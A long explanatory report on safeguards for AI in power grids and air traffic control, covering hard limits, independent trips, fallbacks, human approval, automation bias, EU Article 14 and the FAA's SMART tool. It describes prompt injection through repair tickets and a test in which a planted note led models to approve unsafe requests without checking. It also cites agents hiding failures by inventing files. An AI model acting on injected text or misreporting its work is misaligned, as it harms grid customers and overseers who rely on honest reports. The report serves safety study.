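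A rate limit restricts how fast the equipment can change. Suppose the regulator can move by only one setting every 15 minutes. With the stuck sensor, going from setting 9 to setting 16 would take 90 minutes instead of 10, even without the voltage limit. This gives staff more time to notice the fault, but it also slows useful changes. On the hot afternoon, moving from setting 9 to 12 would take half an hour, and customers at the far end of the feeder would have low voltage for longer. Trading firms face a similar choice when they limit how quickly their software can send orders.

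Neither limit prevents harm from actions it allows. A model could still wear out the regulator by switching it back and forth as often as the rate limit allows, or keep the voltage too low. The protection also depends on who can change the limits. If an engineer can raise the 126-volt limit from an office computer, an attacker with the engineer's password can too. The utility could require a technician to change the limit at the regulator, which would make adjustments slower but much harder to abuse.

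### The independent safety system

An independent safety system uses its own sensor to detect dangerous conditions and then trips (shuts down or disconnects) the equipment. It does not take the model's output as an input, so the model's recommendations cannot delay a trip. For example, the utility could install a relay at the substation that opens the feeder's breaker if the voltage stays above 130 for several seconds.

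The standard IEC 61511 sets requirements for safety systems in process plants, such as refineries and chemical works. If a plant's ordinary control system does not itself meet the standard, it must be separate enough that its failures cannot compromise the safety system. The two may not normally share a device, such as a sensor, if its failure could both create the danger and disable the protection. An exception requires an analysis showing that the overall risk is acceptable. Designers must also consider whether a single cause could make several layers of protection fail.

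The standard also defines four levels of reliability for safety functions. At the second level, a function that acts on demand must fail less than once in 100 times it is needed. Power lines have separate standards for their protective relays, but the same questions about independence apply.

CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make decisions about physical safety. Its guidance cites no experiment for this judgement, but it is hard to see why a utility would take the risk when a simple relay can do the job. A language model could still summarise the relay's records afterwards, but it should not be able to change the voltage at which the relay trips or delay a trip.

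A safety system protects only against the dangers its designers considered. The overvoltage relay would not react to a series of damaging voltage swings that stay between 114 and 126 volts. Tripping the relay can also cause harm, because disconnecting the feeder during a heatwave leaves people without air conditioning. An attacker who wants a blackout might raise the voltage to trip the relay.

Whether a check uses independent measurements can matter more than how strict it is. Xia tested this in a simulation of a distribution feeder with 26 solar installations. Software checked requests to let the installations send more power into the grid and was supposed to reject any that would push the voltage outside its limits. When an attacker falsified the solar data, a check that relied on that data approved 95% of unsafe requests, while one that also read four independent customer meters approved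 about 3%.

The extra check also rejected 22% of safe requests, although all the safe requests in the test were close to the voltage limit, which made them hard to judge. Requiring a wider safety margin instead worked much worse. With a margin of 1%, the original check rejected every safe request and still approved 22% of the unsafe ones.

Even with independent meters, the improved check approved 20% of unsafe requests when Xia designed attacks to defeat it. Mistakes in the utility's records were also hard to detect. When the records assigned a solar installation to the wrong one of the feeder's three phases, the improved check approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the original check. The meters were not fully independent, because their labels came from the same records.

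### Building the fallback

The fallback has to work without the model. CISA recommends that owners set thresholds for returning to non-AI operation, for example when the model's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. The utility already has conventional automation to return to, because the regulator's controller can keep its own output near a fixed voltage without the sensor at the far end. The engineers choose these conditions for switching to it:

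- The model misses two recommendations in a row.
- The far-end sensor and nearby customer meters differ by more than 3 volts.
- The voltage stays outside 114 to 126 volts for 15 minutes.
- Someone reconnects the feeder in a way that the training data did not cover.

The last condition concerns the range of situations for which the utility has tested its model. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, call this range the operational design domain. They cite a safety standard under which a system should detect when it has left this domain and switch to a safe fallback. They also find that agents in critical systems generally lack safety guarantees for unfamiliar situations, so a utility shouldn't expect the model itself to recognise when it has left the domain. A simple program outside the model should check all four conditions.

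The operator also needs a switch that activates the fallback at any time, without help from the supplier. When the fallback takes over, the controller should choose a new setting from its own measurement. Keeping the model's last setting might preserve the error that triggered the fallback. A person should decide when to turn the model back on, because automatic switching in both directions could leave the feeder alternating between the model and the fallback.

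The fallback limits how long a detected fault can continue, but it does nothing about an error too small to cross a threshold. It can also become inadequate over time. Suppose the model controls the voltage so well that the utility connects more homes and solar panels to the feeder. The conventional controller may then be unable to keep the voltage within limits, which would make switching the model off dangerous. The utility should check the fallback before adding anything to the feeder. It should also hold regular drills, since operators can lose the skills for manual control.

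### Agents in power systems and prompt injection

The utility's model has so far been a small forecaster that outputs one number, but researchers are now giving language-model agents much broader tasks in power systems, mostly in simulation. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes agents at RTE, the French transmission operator, that use the company's grid simulator through 34 software tools. An agent can load a model of the network, disconnect a line in it and report which limits the change would violate. In early tests the agents completed such studies on full-size models of the French grid, but Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how reliably they do so.

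Other agents propose repairs. One described in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) found that a line outage had raised the voltage too far at two points in a simulated grid. It then reduced the generators' output and reran the simulation to confirm that the problem was gone. Its tools can also switch lines and disconnect customers. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to recommend which lines to open when a utility cuts power to prevent wildfires. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), a language model helps train another controller by suggesting safer alternatives to some of the controller's past actions.

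*TwinGridShield* (2026) compares several earlier grid agents and finds no explicit safety check on the actions of two of them, while a third tests its actions in a simulation first. The paper proposes an explicit check for every action, but according to Xia, this check accepted 30% of unsafe actions when its records overstated the capacity of power lines by 20%. Picault and Goubet say that in live operation, critical actions should need a person's explicit approval, and agents should get only the tools appropriate to the user's role. Someone running the grid, for example, should not have an agent with tools for redesigning it.

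Agents that read text are also vulnerable to prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. *TwinGridShield* points out that in a control centre, this text could come from a repair ticket, a supplier's manual or a note attached to an alarm. If an agent reads repair tickets before recommending a voltage, anyone who can write a ticket may be able to influence the recommendation. Filters can catch some of these instructions but not all, because people can phrase the same instruction in many ways.

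Xia also tested how three Claude models responded to a misleading note saying that verification was unnecessary. The models had to decide whether solar installations could safely send more power into the simulated feeder, and they could consult independent meters. Without the note, they usually checked the meters even though nobody had told them to, and none of their decisions on requests with falsified data led to unsafe voltages. With the note, the smallest model approved 2 of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, and the middle one approved 1 after reading meters in the wrong places. The largest model was not misled.

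A separate safety check outside the agents blocked all three approvals. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but the check doesn't read the note, so the note can't change its decision. The utility could get similar protection from the limits on its regulator. If an injected instruction made an agent recommend setting 16 and the operator approved it, the regulator still wouldn't raise its output above 126 volts. An agent with more tools could do harm elsewhere, for example by disconnecting customers, so the engineers would need to add every tool to their list of paths and set separate limits for each.

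## Requiring a person to approve each action

The hard limit in the utility's voltage regulator blocks settings that are always dangerous. It permits many others that are wrong only at certain times, such as setting 4 on a hot afternoon, and the operator has to catch those. The operator therefore needs time to check, information that doesn't come from the model, the competence to judge it, and the authority to refuse.

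Any of these conditions can be missing even when the screen shows an approval button. An operator who sees only the far-end sensor can confirm that a recommendation fits the reading, but not that the reading is correct. A new employee who has never set a feeder's voltage by hand has nothing to compare the recommendation with. Authority is the easiest condition to overlook. If approving takes one click but refusing means phoning a supervisor and filling in a form, people will avoid refusing when they are busy. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

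### The time test

A person can prevent harm only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time to harm

Suppose the operator approves a setting that is too low, the far end of the feeder drops to 105 volts, and air-conditioner motors start to burn out after 20 minutes (an invented figure). The operator notices the low reading within 5 minutes, takes 6 more to work out that the setting is wrong rather than the sensor, 2 to choose a better setting and 1 to send it. The correction takes 14 minutes, so the arrangement passes the test. At night the same operator also covers another desk and checks this screen only every 15 minutes. The correction can then take up to 24 minutes, so the arrangement fails, even though the model and the interface are the same. The engineers should run the test with the slowest response they expect on any shift.

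The regulator's rate limit slows the damage, but it also slows the operator's correction. The utility could solve this by letting the operator return to an earlier setting without waiting.

Waiting for a person to approve an action can cause harm when a problem, such as a short circuit, needs an immediate response. Hurrying the operator isn't a safe solution because it may make them more likely to accept bad advice, though the research is unclear. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

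### Ten feeders and one operator

Suppose the utility extends the model to ten feeders and assigns them all to one operator. At 12 recommendations an hour per feeder, the operator receives 120 an hour. If a proper check takes 45 seconds, checking an hour's recommendations takes 90 minutes. The operator can properly check at most 80 an hour, and only with no phone calls, alarms or breaks.

The recommendations arrive in batches of ten every five minutes, but checking a batch properly takes seven and a half minutes. After an hour, a conscientious operator would have 40 recommendations waiting, and the newest would be checked half an hour after the reading it was based on. Most people would instead speed up to 30 seconds per recommendation, which is fast enough to keep pace. The screen would look the same as before, so the utility's managers may never learn that the checks have become worse.

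A second operator would solve the problem, since each would then have 45 minutes of review an hour. The utility could also stop asking for approval when the model recommends no change. If 70% of recommendations are for no change, the remaining 36 an hour would take 27 minutes to review. But then nobody would review the model's output if it kept recommending no change while the voltage fell, so a conventional program should raise an alarm when the voltage reading from an independent meter leaves the normal range.

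Sharma and Pursiainen describe a different arrangement, "human in command", in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the conditions under which the system must call them in, and the system acts within those bounds. They recommend it for crises and other strategic decisions. For the utility, it would mean active control, so the utility would have to base its safety argument on the limits rather than on approval. This would be more honest than claiming that a person does 120 reviews an hour when they have time for only 80.

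### How fast people process information

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second. The estimate is useful for judging approval, but it does not mean that a person can check more than two 4-bit recommendations every second.

Zheng and Meister work out how many different actions a person could take in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. In typing, how hard someone strikes each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word and Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character, that makes 10 bits a second.

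One way to test whether slow fingers cause the limit is to measure some of the world's best performers at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, which is 65 bits, and a recent record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who recalled 1,467 binary digits after studying them for five minutes took in 4.9 bits a second, and one who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in 17.7.

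Much of the dispute is about what to count. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 to 50 bits a second, including 13 for listening to English and 39 for speech in 17 languages. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper comparing human speech with animal communication, gives nearly the same two figures and attributes the higher one to counting sounds and the lower one to counting words. Lawrence (2025), in *AI and Security*, estimates about 2,000 bits a minute for a speaker, or 33 a second. Like Zheng and Meister, he assumes 160 words a minute, but he assigns 12 bits to each word where they assign 5.

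Other critics say the method gives too low a rate. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the *New York Times* (Zimmer, 2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a vastly higher one. *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More*, a 2011 paper, argues that the standard laboratory method systematically underestimates the capacity of skilled movement. These objections matter less for an operator at a screen, who is doing a conscious task with a definite result, and Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for tasks of that kind. The figure for approval may be even lower. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the capacity for selecting and prioritising information at 3 to 4 bits a second.

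The utility can't use these figures to determine how long a review should take. At 10 bits a second, an operator could register the number 12 in under half a second. The operator spends the other 44 seconds reading the meters, remembering what the feeder did yesterday and deciding whether 12 makes sense. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain implants, explains that the rate measures how quickly a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task. An operator who approves everything removes almost no uncertainty, however quickly they press the button.

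Zheng and Meister also observe that the senses handle a great deal in parallel, but conscious thought seems to deal with one task at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. The operator therefore can't review ten feeders at once, which is why the calculation above adds the review times together. A language model can also write advisory notes much faster than anyone can read them. The 200-word note carries about 1,200 bits, which would take two minutes to read at 10 bits a second, or about half a minute at the faster rates that Zheng and Meister list for reading.

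### What people do with wrong advice

Even with enough time, people often follow a machine's wrong recommendation. They may not check it, may check and explain away the contradiction, or may look at the correct reading without taking it in. These are all forms of automation bias, which leads to errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it.

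The best-known measurement comes from an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how they put 80 students through a simple flight simulation. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could make mistakes but the other instruments were always right.

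| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one. The students thought the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94%, so overconfidence in it doesn't explain why they followed wrong instructions. Warning the utility's operators that the model makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough.

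As the last row of the table shows, the students did better overall with the aid, because it was usually right. For many purposes, that would be a good reason to keep it. But approval is meant to catch the model's errors, and the students stopped only about a third of the aid's bad instructions. If the utility's operator did no better, about two-thirds of the wrong settings would go through. The worst case might not improve at all, since an operator who misses one bad setting because of a false reading will probably miss the next one too.

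Unlike control-room operators, the students had only ten minutes' practice and nothing at stake, but professionals can make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports a simulator study in which the cockpit's warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The pilots had been reminded that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, and afterwards said that the message alone would not have justified it. In a separate study, 75% of crews with an automated checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper one.

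Later research gives some reason to expect experts to do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four, all of which had experts doing tasks from their own jobs. Where studies with experts on realistic tasks did find a bias, it was much weaker. Many of the stronger results came from online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public and classed 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other as automation bias. The experiment could not measure omissions because participants had no chance to notice a problem that the system had missed.

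Omissions are a particular worry with AI models. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a model given a narrow task may leave out a safety problem it would otherwise have reported, and that a clinician relying on the model is then unlikely to find the problem alone. An operator who gets voltage advice from a model could miss a failing transformer in the same way.

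The broadest evidence on people working with AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did better than the person alone but modestly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to lose ground on decisions and to do better on creating content such as text. It also tended to gain when the person was the stronger of the two and to lose when the AI was.

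This is a problem for the utility, because it would normally buy a model that sets voltages better than its operators do, and approving a setting is a decision. But the experiments measured average performance, and a utility might accept slightly worse voltages every day to have someone who stops a disastrous setting once a year. The meta-analysis doesn't show whether human approval stops such rare errors, and experiments published by 2023 can't have tested today's agents.

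### Approving an agent's actions

The approval problem is harder with an agent because an agent requests permission so often. Suppose the utility replaces its forecaster with a language-model agent. Before recommending a setting, the agent requests permission to open a data file, fetch the weather, run a simulation and read a repair ticket. If 19 of 20 requests are harmless, the operator comes to assume that approving is safe and approves the harmful one too.

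*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This also happens outside AI. In 2022, a Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings before a mistaken order went through. A person reviewing an AI agent's actions also has more to follow: the agent's plan, the tools it chose, the values it passed to them and the results. A sequence of actions may do harm even if each one looks reasonable.

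Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced software developers who supervised coding agents. The developers tended to save effort by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and by assuming code was correct if it passed its automated tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to fix. An operator could take the same shortcut by reading an agent's summary instead of the meters. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research that found agents hiding their failures, for example by inventing files or using a different source from the one requested.

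Reviewers' habits may also shape later models. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of success and trains the next model on it, tired reviewers will reward whatever is easiest to approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that such training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which is plausible, but they haven't measured the effect. The utility can avoid this problem by scoring the model only on the voltages that independent meters record, not on how often operators approve its actions.

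There is still little direct evidence on how well people review AI agents' actions before approving them. Much of it comes from programmers, and some of it is their own accounts of boredom and lapses of attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a larger randomised trial of a simpler task, in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The trial doesn't measure how many bad commands a grid operator would approve, but it gives the utility a reason to make refusing a command as quick as approving it.

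### Losing the skill to supervise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator to handle whatever they could not foresee. The operator then has less practice than before, because the machine does the routine work. Operators also monitor the machine poorly, since people can't stay alert for long when watching a display on which almost nothing happens.

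Bainbridge also pointed out that a company usually automates a decision because the machine makes it better or faster than a person, but then asks a person to check that the machine has decided correctly. If the machine weighs more information than the operator can, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Suppose the utility's operators had set voltages by hand for years before the model was installed. They remember how this feeder behaves in a heatwave, so they can recognise an odd recommendation. Five years later, half of them have left, and their replacements have only ever approved the model's settings. The model may be as good as ever, but the approval step and the manual fallback are both weaker. No single change to the system caused this, so a utility that repeats its review only after changes would miss it.

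Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and loss of skill. They also cite, as initial evidence, measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though writing essays is very different from working in a control room. The claim that people lose skills without practice is better supported, because it is a familiar fact in other settings, and accidents in aviation and air defence have involved operators who relied on automation they no longer fully understood.

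One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. This second point applies less to a small voltage model that the utility updates once a year, because operators could learn its weaknesses if they sometimes see it fail and find out why.

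### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A more hopeful reply is that oversight can work if companies design it properly. Mitchell and colleagues themselves list more than a dozen measures, including better screens, training, breaks and rotation between tasks, though the evidence for these measures is uneven.

In a later simulator study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Trained operators may therefore reject more bad recommendations but still overlook problems the model does not flag. An alarm from an independent meter is a better safeguard than training against such oversights.

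In the same study, two-person crews missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. Two operators looking at the same screen may each expect the other to check. The utility would probably gain more by giving the second operator a different source of information, such as the substation reading, although the study didn't test this.

Making people accountable has a less certain effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. A memo telling operators that they are responsible might therefore have no effect.

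Some measures require the reviewer to think before approving. The utility could ask its operators to choose a setting before they see the model's:

1. The screen shows the voltage readings, the present setting and the demand, but not the recommendation.
2. The operator enters a setting.
3. The screen reveals the recommendation. If the two match, the operator sends the command.
4. If they differ, the operator checks the substation reading and chooses again.

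Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of commitment because people are more likely to agree with an AI whose answer they see first. The commitment also keeps operators in practice and produces a useful record. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure of automation bias that the utility could calculate from its own logs, which is how often a person starts with the right answer and changes it to the machine's wrong one. However, the extra step slows operators down. If each check takes 60 seconds instead of 45, one operator can handle at most 60 an hour instead of 80, which is enough for five feeders instead of six. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike such systems.

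Having the model explain more is a weaker remedy. Mitchell and colleagues note that explanations can be wrong, that users rarely study them closely, and that fluent explanations can increase misplaced trust.

Breaks and rotation are meant to counter fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues propose both but give no figures for how many more errors a rested reviewer catches. Moving operators between desks with and without the model would at least preserve their skill. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. A utility could have operators control one feeder manually on a mild day at little risk.

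Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reserving approval for actions that need human judgement and letting software check the rest. This is probably the most useful measure for the agent with 20 requests. The utility could approve the 19 harmless types of request once, in writing, so that the operator only has to review the voltage setting. It should enforce this division through the permissions of the agent's account, so that the agent can't reclassify an action as harmless.

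Companies can also monitor the reviewers. Warning signs include reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Companies can test reviewers more directly by planting errors to see whether they catch them. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the same data to judge staff. An operator who knows that short reviews look bad may just wait longer before clicking.

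### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that these include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one whose failure may endanger health, safety or property.

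If the utility were in Europe, a model that decided when to disconnect an overloaded line would very likely qualify. It is less clear whether the utility's voltage adviser would. The utility could argue that the voltage regulator's hard limit protects customers whatever the model recommends, but the authorities might reply that the limit doesn't prevent damage from low voltage. The utility would need legal advice before relying on its argument.

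Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

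Where appropriate, the system must also have built-in constraints that it can't override. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties directly cover two of the conditions for approval, competence and authority. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for a review or require an independent source of information. It also doesn't require a person to approve each action. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act permits fully automated operation, as long as people can oversee it. A company could comply with a human on the loop, so compliance with Article 14 is not evidence that the second premise of the safety argument holds.

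The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery. They also argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because companies build agents to work largely without people.

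Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Such a policy can then be worse than having none, because it reassures the public, which lets a government adopt an algorithm that would otherwise look too unreliable, and it moves the blame for mistakes from those who chose the system to the person who was supposed to catch the mistakes.

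Green's evidence concerns government decisions, such as those of courts and welfare agencies, but the utility could make the same mistake. Its board might approve a doubtful model because an operator will check every setting, and then give that operator ten feeders, which leaves too little time to check them all. If a bad setting then burns out motors across a neighbourhood, the log will record that the operator, who had the authority to refuse it, approved it.

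Article 14 does require oversight to be effective, and it names automation bias as a danger. On a strict reading, a system that nobody can oversee would break the law. We don't know whether regulators will read it that way, since the duties don't yet apply. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks say little about whether overseers can realistically do what is asked of them.

Green proposes that before an institution adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. For the utility, that evidence would be the share of wrong settings that its own operators catch at their normal workload, on both day and night shifts. Until the utility has that figure, it should calculate the possible harm as if the operator approves everything, which was $120,000 for one feeder and a two-hour fault.

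## Models connected to radar

An air traffic controller can't go and look at an aircraft 100 miles away and knows its position mainly from sensors. If a model reads the same sensors, a false position can mislead them both, so the controller's approval is no longer an independent check. The utility's operator, by contrast, can compare a suspicious voltage with a customer's meter or send someone to look at the line.

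### From echo to symbol

Radar measures distance by timing an echo. A transmitter sends out a radio pulse, which bounces off an aircraft and returns to a receiver. If the echo returns after a thousandth of a second, the pulse has travelled 300 kilometres there and back, so the aircraft is 150 kilometres away.

A radar echo doesn't identify the aircraft, so air traffic control also uses secondary radar. This sends a radio query to a transponder on the aircraft, which replies with an identity code and an altitude. Software joins successive replies into a track, which appears on the controller's screen as a moving symbol with a label.

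The symbol can look the same when the data behind it are wrong. A transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code, or the software may attach one aircraft's reply to another's track. An attacker could also jam the signals with noise or spoof them by transmitting false ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, found gaps in how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) manages both threats, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

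A controller who doubts a symbol can ask the pilot by radio, but an officer watching for enemy missiles has nobody to ask. The pilot's answer is a better check on position than on altitude, because the pilot's altimeter often shares a sensor with the transponder.

### Three uses and their time to harm

Radar data support decisions on different timescales. Traffic planners choose flight routes hours ahead, while controllers keep aircraft apart from minute to minute. Two airliners flying towards each other, each at 480 knots, would cover the usual minimum separation of 5 nautical miles in about 19 seconds. A long-range radar antenna takes around 12 seconds to complete a rotation, so the controller might see only one or two new positions in that time.

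Air defence crews may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire at an approaching aircraft. Officers who watch for nuclear attack may have longer, since an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but they need most of that time to confirm the warning and inform their leaders.

| Use | Time to harm | What approval can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Planning traffic flow | Hours | Several people can check a plan and change it again later |
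| Separating aircraft | Minutes or less | A controller can check a conflict if the warning comes early enough |
| Air defence and missile warning | Under a minute to about half an hour | People can look for confirmation, but a launch is usually irreversible |

A promise that "a human decides" is therefore much more reassuring for a route planner than for a missile battery. The same software can also move from one use to another. If a planning tool began sending suggestions to controllers a few minutes before a possible collision, its operators could no longer rely on having hours to correct a mistake.

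### The FAA's planning tool

SMART, the FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, is the main current example of AI in traffic planning. Air Space Intelligence is building it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. The tool combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes, airport capacity and controller staffing. It predicts where demand will exceed capacity and suggests different routes or departure times.

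SMART will eventually form part of a larger system called Flow Management Data and Services. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) says this system will analyse aircraft positions in real time, along with flight plans and airline schedules. The position data matter less to SMART than to a controller, because a position error of a few miles rarely changes a plan for traffic two hours from now.

The FAA launched the tool on 21 September 2026 around Washington's three main airports. As Ryan reported, FAA specialists in Washington analyse its output and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. The FAA extended the tool nationwide on 10 November.

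Descriptions of the tool's use differ. In AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says a controller would get notice of a conflict up to two hours ahead, instead of the current 15 minutes. Phillip Buckendorf, the contractor's chief executive, told KUNR that the tool is for traffic managers, who oversee the flow of flights rather than the distance between them. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* likewise presents it as a planning layer for use before departure.

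### The case that humans decide

Buckendorf says the AI does the computation and a traffic manager decides whether to accept the result. Duffy has said a human will always manage American airspace and has called the tool essentially "dumb AI", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that SMART is separate from the systems in towers and en route centres, and that controllers keep authority over aircraft separation.

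This is a stronger argument than a promise of human approval alone. A planner usually has time to replace a bad route, and if the planner doesn't, a controller will still keep the aircraft apart. The likely result of an error is delay and wasted fuel.

But a planning error can make the controller's job harder. In an invented example, a controller can safely handle 15 aircraft in one block of airspace, and SMART sends 22 there because its forecast misses a storm on another route. The controllers could slow some flights or have them circle, but they would have less time for each aircraft, so the risk of a collision would rise even though SMART had sent no commands to their screens.

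The reviewers may also miss the same hazards as the model. Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He argued that SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find routes around it. But if those predictions were wrong, reviewers in Washington, Warrenton and a local facility could all look at the same forecast and approve the same bad route. Three approvals would add little protection unless someone consulted another source, such as pilots already near the storm.

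The FAA's early results don't show how well the review works. Ryan reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day over the first 50 days. US controllers handle more than 45,000 flights a day, so if SMART made suggestions for just 1% of them, reviewers would have more than 450 to check each day. Judging the review would require knowing how many suggestions the reviewers rejected, why they rejected them, and how many bad ones they missed.

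### Objections from Congress and controllers

On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend it. He objected to using his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. He said he had been told that controllers were neither consulted on its design nor trained to use it before the launch (Common Dreams, *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*).

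Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported on 2 October that speaking to Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, however, Beyer helped lead a letter asking the FAA to pause SMART. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, he wanted the agency to show that SMART was safe through feedback from controllers and independently verified testing.

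The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), asks how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. It also asks whether staff can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether the FAA records those overrides. Managers need a record of both the recommendation and what happened afterwards to learn whether the people approving recommendations catch errors.

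In the letter, the lawmakers also asked whether the FAA had classified SMART as "high-impact" AI. Federal guidance treats AI in traffic control systems as high-impact, which requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and sufficient training for operators. Calling SMART a planning tool could affect the classification, even though its advice changes controllers' workload.

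The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and therefore declined to predict the tool's effect on controllers, according to TPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Controllers know what happens when a traffic plan fails, so if designers leave them out, they lose a good source of information about possible failures. The union's statement is not evidence that SMART is unsafe.

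The FAA extended the tool nationwide 50 days into a planned 90-day validation. Bedford said airlines and others had asked to test it on routes outside the capital region. At the December hearing, Representative Hank Johnson pressed him for the benchmarks that would show SMART was ready to expand. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, Bedford said the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the effort but named no specific benchmarks.

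### A failure of radar and radio together

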